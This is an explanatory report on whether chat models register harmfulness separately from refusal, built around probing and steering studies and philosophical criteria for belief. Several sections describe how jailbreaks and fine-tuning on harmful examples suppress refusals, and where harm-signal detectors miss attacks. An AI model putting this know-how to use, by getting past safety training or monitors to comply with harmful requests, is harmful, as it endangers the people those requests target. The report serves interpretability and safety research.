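# What it means for a language model to register that an output is harmful

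## The question, the terms and the tests for belief

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them further to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with fraud. The trained models still answer some harmful requests as written, and they answer more when someone uses a *jailbreak*, an input or setting that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

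Researchers who study these failures can also record the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. A simple classifier can often use those numbers to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, but its result does not always match the model's response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three chat models' internal states at the last word of harmful requests that the models had answered. On average, those states were closer to the states for harmful requests the models had refused than to the states for harmless requests. So a classifier using these states would have flagged most of the requests, even though the models answered them.

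Zhao and colleagues call this the model's "internal belief" that a request is harmful, which is a strong phrase for a result about which cluster a list of numbers falls into. Deciding whether the model knew that it was helping with something harmful depends partly on experiments and partly on what one takes "know" to require.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of *layers*. At each token's position, a layer gathers information from that token and the ones before it (a step called *attention*), passes the result through a small neural network, and adds its output to the list it received. The list at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*, which contains thousands of numbers in current models. The model uses the last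 layer's hidden state at the last position to predict the next token, adds the chosen token to the input, and repeats the process.

The hidden state at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the question "How do I pick the lock on my own shed?", the hidden state at "lock" cannot reflect the shed, which comes later. A *request-level reading* therefore takes one harm score for the whole prompt at one of its last tokens. A *token-level reading* gives a separate score at every token of the prompt or the answer.

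Before a chat model receives the user's words, the software puts them into a *chat template*, a fixed frame of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends. A few of these markers come between the user's last word and the first word of the answer, and the hidden states at all of them can draw on the entire request. A *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text, has learned neither this template nor a policy of refusing. Refusal is a property of the output. It usually takes the form of a stock apology, and Zhao and colleagues, like many others, counted refusals by searching the answers for such phrases.

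### Probes, directions and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's hidden state alone. To build one for harm, researchers run the model on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, save the hidden states, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. They often report its performance as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), when a probe does well, researchers conclude that the model has learned information relevant to the property.

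The simplest probes use a *direction*, a line in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. A common way to find one is the difference in means, which subtracts the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Suppose that a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the averages were (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (2, 0), since the averages differ only in the first number, and the midpoint between them would be (1, 1). If a new request produced the state (1.5, 3), it would lie 0.5 past the midpoint along this direction, on the harmful side, so the probe would classify it as harmful.

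Even in this small example, the classification depends on the rule. Zhao and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the new state and each group average, then subtract one from the other. For (1.5, 3), the cosine is 0.80 with the harmful average and 0.89 with the harmless one, so their rule would narrowly classify the same state as harmless. The second number is unrelated to harm, but because it is large, it strongly affects the angle that the cosine measures. This made-up example does not imply that the two rules often disagree in real models. But any reading of harm depends on a rule and a threshold, and Zhao and colleagues say that their threshold of zero may not be the right one, since the clusters are likely to overlap.

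*Steering* tests whether the direction affects the model's output. Researchers add the direction to a model's hidden states, or remove it, and let the remaining layers run. Adding (2, 0) to the typical harmless state (0, 1) gives (2, 1), exactly the average harmful state. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction has some causal effect on refusal, which a probe alone cannot show.

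From here on, *harm signal* means any pattern inside the model that can be used to tell whether an output is harmful. The term does not imply that the model believes anything.

### Deceived or overpowered

In this report, a model that produces harmful text is *deceived* if it does so because it does not represent the text or the request as harmful. It is *overpowered* if it does represent the harm but something else determines the output, such as a suppressed tendency to refuse or a strong tendency to continue a text that has already begun.

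Zhao and colleagues found that different kinds of jailbreak affected the harm and refusal scores differently. Some jailbreaks rephrase a request using persuasion techniques, and in some of these cases the harm score turned negative, meaning that the models' states resembled those for harmless requests. Other jailbreaks append a string of optimised characters or embed the request in a prewritten template. With these, the refusal score generally fell, but the harm score stayed high in some cases.

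The difference matters for repair. A deceived model needs better recognition, which might mean training on more disguised requests. More training on how to refuse would help little, because the model doesn't register the harm that should trigger a refusal. An overpowered model already recognises the harm, so the repair is to make that recognition have more effect on its output. The difference also matters for monitoring, because a monitor that relies on the model's own harm signal will tend to miss whatever the model misses. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harm score and tested it on attacks that had succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. It caught all of the appended strings and all of the prepared frames, but only 41.6% of the persuasive rephrasings.

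A low harm score, however, may mean either that the model did not represent the harm or that it represented the harm in a form this probe does not detect. "Deceived" is therefore the harder verdict to establish, because it requires showing that a representation of the harm is absent.

Most experiments in this field, including those of Zhao and colleagues, measure harm in the request. A reading at the end of the prompt is taken before the model has written anything. But people want to prevent harm in the text the model produces, and a request and its answer can differ in whether they are harmful. A harmful request may get a vague or useless answer that helps nobody, an innocent question about a child's fever may get a dangerous dose, and a long answer may start harmlessly and become harmful later. In such a case, a model might have classified the request correctly and still have no signal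 about what it is writing at the four-hundredth token. "Overpowered" would then be true of the request and "deceived" of the answer, and readings of the request alone cannot show whether this has happened.

### Four senses of registering

In the weakest sense, a model registers harm if an outsider can read the harm from its hidden states. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, a stock example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats, but smoke has no beliefs about fire. Some research has treated carrying information as enough. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the strong assumption behind a popular kind of probing, that a model represents a property if and only if probes can consistently predict it. On that assumption, a good harm probe would be enough to show that the model represents harm. But a hidden state may carry information that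 no later layer uses, and a probe can detect that information even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

The word "representation" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Engineers use it for any internal state of a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that this loose usage exists alongside a narrower one, in which a representation encodes information that the system can exploit. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the loose usage for engineering but holds that anyone who moves on to the philosophical sense must explain what determines the state's content. The paper gives particular weight to how later processing uses the state.

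In a stronger sense of registering, the information about harm in the model's hidden state affects its output. The effect might be a refusal, but it might also be a warning, a euphemism or a sinister tone in a villain's speech.

Registering harm may also mean that the harm is *reportable*: the model can state it in words when asked or given the chance. (For humans, the global-workspace account explains reportability by a state's becoming available to many processes at once.) Zhao and colleagues appended to their requests a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. A correct "yes" doesn't show that the model drew on a state it had when it complied, because it reads the question along with the request and may work out the answer on the spot. Their steering experiment strengthens the case. When they pushed harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the models' answers began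 to flip from "no" to "yes", which ties the report to the signal.

Belief is the most demanding sense of "register", and the design of a harm probe almost guarantees that it can't show belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probing finds concepts, such as *cat*, whereas the object of a belief is a whole proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. A harm probe returns the label "harmful" without identifying what is harmful, who would be harmed, or whether the model takes its own answer to be what would cause the harm. Probes can decode propositions, but they need separate training for each one, so they find only those that a researcher has thought to look for.

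None of these senses guarantees the next. A signal of harm can be readable in the model's hidden states but have no effect on the output, and a signal that does affect the output can still be one the model is unable to report. A model can also say "this is harmful" because the sentence is a likely continuation, regardless of what its hidden states encoded beforehand.

### From readable to used: Harding's criteria

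*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Harding (2023), carefully examines the step from a signal that can be read in a model to one the model uses. Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into a hidden state, and a downstream part, which turns the hidden state into an output. She proposes that the pattern of hidden states over a set of inputs represents a property if the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a hidden state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

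Information is the easy part, and here probes are the right instrument. Write Z for the label (harmful or harmless) and h for the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the hidden state and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be smaller than H(Z | h). A low error therefore guarantees a certain amount of information. If half the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is one bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits on new prompts then shows that the hidden states carry at least about 0.8 bits about harmfulness.

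Harding's test for whether a model uses information about a property is to erase that information, leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged and let the downstream layers run. If the output gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Both erasing the information and preserving the rest are difficult. Nobody knows how the downstream layers decode harmfulness, so the erasure has to stop every plausible probe from detecting it, not just the one the researchers trained. The same numbers also encode many other properties, so the researchers must use further probes to check that they have not damaged those.

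The phrase "in the way one would expect" also matters. Harding illustrates it with a grammatical example from a referee. A model is about to continue "the man with the children" and assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If erasing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using number. If it makes the model output "was" instead, something else has gone wrong. By the same standard, erasing a harm signal should leave a model undecided between refusing and helping. If the model refuses less but also no longer follows the request, the experiment has shown little about harm.

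Misrepresentation is the most useful of the three criteria for telling deceived models from overpowered ones. Harding distinguishes a state that misrepresents a property from a pattern that does not represent it at all. A deceived model could have either problem. It might have no pattern that tracks the dangers of some obscure trade, or it might have a working harm signal that a cleverly worded request has set to the wrong value. Harding's test is to move the state towards the true label, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output improves. If a disguised request has deceived the model in this second way, the model should refuse once researchers set its harm signal to the value that an open request would have produced. An overpowered model's signal already has that value, so the model should go on complying. Researchers must stop at the ordinary value, though, because a large enough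 push along a harmfulness direction may produce refusals whatever the model had represented.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the part of this scheme that makes representation relative to a task, at least in a general theory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The objection about tasks has some force for harm, because a chat model's task can be described in more than one way. When a user requests a threatening letter, the task could be to refuse or to predict a fitting next word. The model may not use harm information to refuse, yet need it to write a letter that threatens. An experiment that measures only refusals would then report that the model does not use the information.

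Harding also limits her claim to what she calls subpersonal representations, which belong to components of a system. Even if a layer represents harm in her sense, we cannot infer from this what the model as a whole thinks, if it thinks.

### What a belief would have to do

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for counting a pattern inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a pattern meets them, the more it helps to treat it as a belief. The paper is about truth, specifically whether a model internally tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag in producing its output. Harm is a different property, but one can apply the requirements to it by asking how the model treats the claim "this request is harmful".

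*Accuracy* requires the pattern to be right on questions where the model ought to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. A harm signal should therefore score a request for help in poisoning a colleague as harmful and a request for a cake recipe as harmless. Contested requests cannot serve as test items, just as Herrmann and Levinstein exclude sentences such as "humans have free will". This pushes the test towards easy cases, where many properties coincide and a probe can score well by tracking the wrong one. Herrmann and Levinstein found this problem in earlier work on a probe for truth, whose training sentences contained no negations. On a set of common facts, its accuracy fell from above 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences with "not". A harm probe might similarly respond to alarming verbs. Zhao and colleagues use the question "how to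 kill the lights in my room?" as a harmless example, and a signal that marks it as harmful is not accurate about harm, even if it scores the poisoning and cake requests correctly.

*Coherence* requires consistent verdicts on sentences that mean the same, on a sentence and its negation, and on logical combinations. A request for a message that will trick an aunt into giving up her bank password should get the same reading whether it is worded politely or bluntly. A signal that gives 0.9 to "this request is harmful" should give about 0.1 to "this request is not harmful". If someone asks for both a cake recipe and the message to the aunt, the combined request should count as harmful because one part is. Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answers, but passing the test doesn't show what the signal tracks. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a signal tracking whether most Westerners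 believe a sentence can be about as coherent as one tracking whether the sentence is true. By the same reasoning, a perfectly coherent harm signal might track what the developer's policy forbids rather than what is harmful.

*Uniformity* is the demand that one decoding rule work across subjects. A probe fitted to fraud and hacking, for example, should also work for poisons. If it does not, the model may have several local signals and no general one. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk more than refusal directions do, which counts somewhat against a uniform harm signal. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in experiments by Marks and Tegmark, where even positive and negative statements about cities seemed to need different directions. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, cite later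 work that is more favorable to uniformity. Bürger and colleagues traced the trouble with negations to a truth signal that occupies two dimensions where earlier probes had looked for one, and Bao and colleagues found consistent truth directions in more capable models. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, and allow that a signal that looks scattered with a crude probe may look orderly with a better one. Variation between harm categories therefore does not rule out finding a uniform harm signal later.

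*Use* overlaps with Harding's criterion of the same name but is stricter, because the model must use the pattern in a role that suits a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for keeping off the rain, it was relying on the belief. To test for harm in the same way, researchers could push the reading of the poisoning request towards "harmless". The refusal and any warnings should then disappear, and the model should deny that the request is dangerous if asked. If only the refusal disappears, the direction may do little more than control refusal.

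Herrmann and Levinstein point out that what a system does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs, and that a liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does. So when an overpowered model complies with a harmful request, its compliance does not prove that the harm signal goes unused. To write an effective blackmail letter, for example, a model may need to understand what would frighten the reader. We could say what using the signal looks like in general only if we knew how the model arrives at its outputs overall, and Herrmann and Levinstein concede that nobody knows this.

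They also leave open how stable over time a belief in a language model must be. This gap matters little for their examples but a lot for harm, because a model that has registered a request as harmful may go on to write hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the context for the next.

### A candidate that fails

Work on truth directions shows most clearly how a promising belief signal can fall short. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) examined several methods that find a direction separating true sentences from false ones, and tested how their readings depend on the preceding text. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, with and without training to follow instructions.

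One of Schouten and colleagues' test questions is whether the shortest period of daylight in New York occurs in December or June. The researchers give the model an answer and use a probe on its hidden state to score how true that answer looks. They then put relevant premises in front, such as that New York lies in the northern hemisphere, and take the score again. The premises should shift the score towards the correct judgement, and they generally did. In two control conditions, the researchers replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements. They divided the shift in each control by the shift from the genuine premises, so 0 means the irrelevant text did not change the score and 1 means it changed the score as much as the real evidence had.

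On the smaller Llama 2 model, a probe trained on questions without premises classified 93% of the answers correctly. But random characters affected it about as much as relevant text did (a score of 1.04), and unrelated statements affected it nearly as much (0.90). A probe of the same type trained on data that included premises reached 96% accuracy. Its scores were lower, at 0.52 and 0.58, but irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text.

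This candidate does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement and badly on coherence, if coherence includes ignoring irrelevant information. The evidence on their use requirement is mixed. Schouten and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter model and moved its internal representation of the premises towards "false". The truth readings of conclusions that followed from those premises fell by about ten percentage points at most, and the readings of conclusions that contradicted the premises rose. The direction therefore takes part in some kind of inference. But they measured the effect with the same direction they had manipulated, so the experiment shows that one truth reading influences another, not yet that either influences what the model writes.

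The sensitivity to gibberish has two possible explanations. The model's own assessment may change, or the assessment may stay the same while the direction that encodes it changes, so that a fixed probe gives the wrong reading. Adarsh and colleagues give the second explanation some support. They compared truth directions with and without context across four models and four datasets, and found that the directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. A probe trained without context could therefore be badly wrong in an early layer even if the model's assessment had stayed the same.

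The same ambiguity affects harm signals, especially under jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work by adding text that has no bearing on whether the request is harmful. If the harm reading drops after such an addition, the model may have stopped representing the harm, which would mean it was deceived. The model may also still represent the harm in a way the probe no longer detects. Or the reading may never have been stable enough to count as a belief, in which case the jailbreak did not deceive the model. A sensible control would be to add irrelevant text of the same length that does not make the model comply, and readings without such a control are somewhat suspect.

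### Belief as a matter of behaviour

All of this assumes that a belief is something to find inside the model, which much of philosophy denies. Dispositionalists think that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways. Interpretationists think that beliefs are what a well-informed interpreter would ascribe to a creature to make sense of it as a whole. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which sets out both views, quotes Donald Davidson on "the whole fabric of belief as evinced in a system of behavior". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a version that goes back to Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns this kind of view into a test by checking whether a model's various outputs fit a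 single underlying belief state from which one could predict them. The results support treating belief as a useful abstraction, but the paper grants that a sceptic could accept them all and still deny that the models believe anything.

On this view, a harm probe is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. To find out whether the model in the opening case believed that it was helping with something harmful, one would look at everything else it does, including whether it calls the request harmful in a fresh conversation, adds a warning to its answer, or advises a third person against following that answer. If these responses consistently treat the request as harmful, the model has the belief, whatever its hidden states contain. If they conflict, no hidden fact settles the question on the behavioural view, and some of its defenders would speak of fragmented or in-between belief.

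Herrmann and Levinstein depart from this tradition for practical reasons. The usual ways of finding out what a person believes do not work on language models. An economist can offer someone a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and watch which bet they take. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want it. Its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it, which nobody can do with a person. This is a good reason to look inside the model, but a weaker reason to conclude that what one finds there is the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that a pattern which meets their requirements can usefully fill the role of a belief.

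*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a problem with applying the behavioural approach to language models. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Many jailbreaks exploit this by presenting a harmful request as part of a fiction. A model that complies may have come to treat the request as harmless, or it may be playing a character who doesn't care about the harm, and the two can look the same from the text alone.

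## Harmfulness and refusal read at different points of a prompt

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in many chat models. Removing it makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers usually find this *refusal direction* by comparing hidden states at the very end of the prompt, and they often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models, Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion). They argue that harmfulness has its own signal, which is clearest a few tokens before the end of the prompt.

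### Before and after the template markers

The readings come from the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Only the template's closing markers separate the two positions.

The researchers compared the positions because of an experiment with those markers. With the full template, the three models refused 100%, 96% and 98% of harmful requests. When the researchers deleted the markers that follow the request, the rates fell to 85.3%, 58.9% and 81.3%. The markers are the same in every prompt and contain no information about the request, so part of the computation that produces a refusal seems to happen at their positions.

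Some of the drop in refusals may occur because the model's chat training did not include prompts without the markers, so the model just continues the text. An answer without a refusal is also not necessarily harmful. When Llama 2 was given a prompt without the markers that requested a tutorial on tricking people into doing things against their will, it began an article about stage magicians.

Zhao and colleagues next divided requests into four groups, by whether the requests were harmful and whether the model refused them. They averaged the hidden states within each of the two groups the model handled well, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average the hidden states of the mishandled requests more closely resembled.

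At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness. Refused harmless requests fell near accepted harmless ones, and accepted harmful requests fell near refused harmful ones. At the end of the template, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, so accepted harmful requests fell near accepted harmless ones. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words. For instance, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options to maximise my money", although a strangle is an ordinary options trade. The researchers also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and each marker after it. The request's last token was the only position where both the refused harmless and the accepted harmful requests grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

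The result at the end of the request is poor evidence about requests that the model answers in ordinary use, because of where the accepted harmful requests came from. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in two of the three harmful collections, and the researchers found accepted examples more easily by leaving the markers out. But a hidden state cannot reflect tokens that come after it, so a request that the model answers without the markers and refuses with them has the same hidden state at its last token in both cases. Such a request naturally resembles the refused ones, since the model refuses it in the normal format. The comparison does show that the state at the end of the request does not determine whether the model will refuse.

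### A score averaged over layers

To give each request a single harm score, Zhao and colleagues take the difference in cosine similarity described earlier and average it over all the layers:

harm score = (1/L) × Σ [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

L is the number of layers, h is the hidden state at the request's last token in a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers. A refusal score is computed the same way at the end of the template, using averages for refused and accepted requests.

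Suppose a model has four layers, with differences of +0.07, +0.04, −0.02 and +0.03. They add up to 0.12, so the harm score, which is their average, is +0.03. This is above the paper's threshold of zero, so the model counts as having an internal belief that the request is harmful.

Differences of +0.15, +0.15, −0.09 and −0.09 also average to +0.03, but here the two later layers clearly indicate "harmless". If those layers shape the answer, complying is consistent with the model's internal reading. The average weights every layer equally, whether or not its signal affects the output. The threshold also treats a score of +0.03 like one of +0.3, although a person with evidence as balanced as +0.03 suggests would probably say they were unsure.

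In Llama 2, the harm and refusal scores rise and fall together across requests the model handles correctly, but they diverge when it makes mistakes. The harmless requests it refuses have clearly negative harm scores, and many of the harmful requests it accepts have positive ones.

### The reply-inversion task

Because scores like these are correlations, Zhao and colleagues sought causal evidence by building two directions from the model's internal states. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the average states for refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. On Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal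 direction was 0.57 for the states of new requests that the model refused and −0.14 for those it accepted.

Both directions can nevertheless produce refusals. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. A sceptic could conclude that the harmfulness direction is only a weaker version of the refusal direction.

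The *reply-inversion task* rules out the simplest form of that objection. It adds to each request the question of whether the request could cause harm, and the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When a model receives a harmful request in the usual way, recognising the harm and tending to refuse both favour the same output. With the added question, recognising the harm favours "Certainly", but a model with a stronger tendency to produce words of refusal should say "No".

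The two directions had opposite effects, as this reasoning predicts. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, so it could affect the answer only through the model's later processing. This strengthens the case that the model has a harm signal it can use. The refusal direction did almost nothing when they applied it the same way, so they added it to the whole prompt, including the template markers. The contrast between the two directions therefore also partly reflects where each was added.

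After the authors posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned whether a "No" in this task is a refusal, since a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The authors replied that they named the direction for its function, and that it may work by eliciting refusal words directly. This concession weakens their argument about harmfulness only a little, but it means the refusal direction may have less to do with declining a request than its name suggests.

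The harmfulness direction might also represent something broader than harmfulness. In other versions of the task, the researchers asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, and the results were similar. Pushing along the direction may make a request look harmful, immoral or forbidden, and the answers to these questions don't show which.

Reply inversion is most relevant to use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements for belief. It shows that changing the signal can change what the model reports about a request, and the steering results show that doing so can also change whether the model refuses. But making a harmless request look harmful is an artificial change, and its success does not prove that the model used the signal when it answered a real harmful request.

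Replication has been uneven. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tried the same kind of steering on two newer models. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the replies. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it flipped 23% at first, but the result failed a stricter test against random directions of the same strength, in which the harmfulness direction flipped none of the replies and moved them slightly towards "safe". This failure is a serious reason to doubt that the result is general, because any large enough push can disturb a model's answers, and the comparison with random directions is meant to rule that out.

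Reblitz-Richardson also studied what refusal depends on when the model isn't artificially pushed towards it or away from it. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. It relied on *patching*, which means copying part of the internal activity from one request into the model's run on the other and measuring how far the output signal moves. Copying only the component along a harm direction moved the refusal signal about a third as far as copying everything. Copying up to 16 directions of moral content moved it no further, although this moved the model's moral judgement about two-thirds as far as a full copy. With so few pairs, the gap between refusal and judgement is not statistically reliable. On Llama 3.1, the harm direction alone accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal and the broader moral content for 0.85.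 Refusal in both models therefore depends partly on something like a harm signal and partly on other information, in proportions that differ between the models.

### Different directions for different harms

The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of request. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in a dataset of harmful requests. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

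These differences affect steering. The researchers put requests about hate, harassment and violence into the reply-inversion task and subtracted one harmfulness direction at a time. The direction for that category made the model answer "No" every time, and so did the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the requests, and a direction averaged over all the categories did so for 52%.

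Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is therefore only partly met. The categories themselves may be uneven, though. Writing campaign material may break a developer's policy without hurting anyone in particular, so the campaigning direction may track what is forbidden more than what is harmful. The category directions were also more alike in Llama 2 than in the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw finer distinctions between harms. If so, a single harm score would miss more of these distinctions as models improve.

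Later work complicates the claim that refusal is the more uniform signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a standard safety-refusal direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B with directions from other collections of refusals, and reports cosine similarities from 0.13 to 0.73. Removing the safety direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but 30% to 50% of refusals remained on requests that a model should decline for other reasons. Refusal directions may therefore be similar across types of harm but differ between reasons for refusing.

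*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives more support to the original picture. It reports that the refusal direction for harmful requests is consistent across tasks, and that the representations of harmless requests the model wrongly refuses lie among those of harmless requests it does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for wrongly refused requests at the end of the request, but not at the end of the template.

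### Retraining and the detector

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harm score persists after a model is trained not to refuse. They collected compliant answers by steering the models against the refusal direction, then fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with these answers. The models began to comply with harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harm scores of those requests barely changed.

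The fine-tuned models seem to be a clear case of overpowering, since the harm is still readable even though training has changed the response. But the training adjusted the models only according to their answers, which put little pressure on them to encode requests differently. The surviving signal may also have lost its influence. The reply-inversion task could test this by showing whether changing the signal in the fine-tuned models still changes their answers about harm.

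Because the score survived, the researchers proposed their detector, Latent Guard, as a safeguard. It flags a request whenever the harm score is positive, and it needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the averages. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of requests Latent Guard classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3's result in brackets.

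| Model | Persuasive rewordings | Prewritten templates | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 41.6 (0.0) | 100.0 (76.0) | 93.9 (45.5) | 100.0 (84.4) |
| Llama 3 | 65.0 (6.8) | 100.0 (50.0) | 59.3 (37.3) | 78.5 (50.0) |
| Qwen2 | 75.0 (17.8) | 53.5 (91.4) | 54.6 (59.4) | 91.6 (50.0) |

These results are impressive for a method that takes so little compute, especially on harmless requests that the models refused. The results on accepted harmful requests deserve more attention than they get, because these requests contain no jailbreak and the models answered them in the normal format. Almost all of them had a positive harm score on Llama 2, but more than 40% had a negative one on Llama 3 and Qwen2. Under the paper's definition, a negative score means the model believed the request was harmless, so the finding that a model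 sees the harm and answers anyway fits Llama 2 much better than the other two. Many of these requests came from a benchmark with 44 categories of unsafe request, some of which models often answer. People might disagree about how harmful these requests are, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible judgements.

A coherent harm signal should stay positive when a harmful request is reworded persuasively, because the request is still for the same thing. On Llama 2, the signal usually did not stay positive. A later section covers why persuasion lowers the score. Prewritten templates did not cause this failure on either Llama model, but the detector missed nearly half of them on Qwen2.

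Performance fell further on material from other sources. On a set of toxic user messages, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions identified about a third of the unsafe ones. The Llama 2 version identified 72.7%, but labelled only 35.3% of the safe messages as safe. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version recognised 21.5% of the sexual content and rated an antisemitic passage about capitalism among the least harmful of the hate texts. This may be partly because the averages came from requests, while many entries in that dataset are statements with no clear instruction.

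Adding a few dozen examples of sexual content to the harmful average fixed much of this, and the Qwen2 version then recognised 94.1% of such content. The model's hidden states had contained the information from the start, but the detector had been comparing them with the wrong average. This makes it harder to treat the score as a measure of what the model believes, because changing the researchers' examples changed the score while the model stayed the same. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that a model has been deceived.

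### Newer and larger models

Llama 2 was released in 2023, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 in 2024. All three were small for their time. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger models.

The separation also appears in newer models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later position. When both directions were taken at the end of the request, the cosine was 0.977. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, that second figure is close to a tautology, because the examples behind the two directions largely overlap. A model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so comparing harmful with harmless requests at one position is nearly the same as comparing refused with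 accepted ones.

How closely the harmfulness and refusal directions align also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and less so in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues' steering worked best at layers 9 and 11 of Llama 3, which has a very similar design. If the directions are similarly aligned there, part of the harmfulness direction's effect on refusal could come from its overlap with the refusal direction.

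Chua and colleagues report the same general structure in five model families, but they compare the families at layers chosen partly because the two directions differ there. Even at those layers, they describe the directions as more entangled in Qwen2.5 and Mistral than in Llama and Gemma. This is hard to reconcile with their separate analysis of Qwen2.5, which found cosines of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of the network. The layer scores they use to find the separation look similar in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which is some evidence that size alone does not remove the separation.

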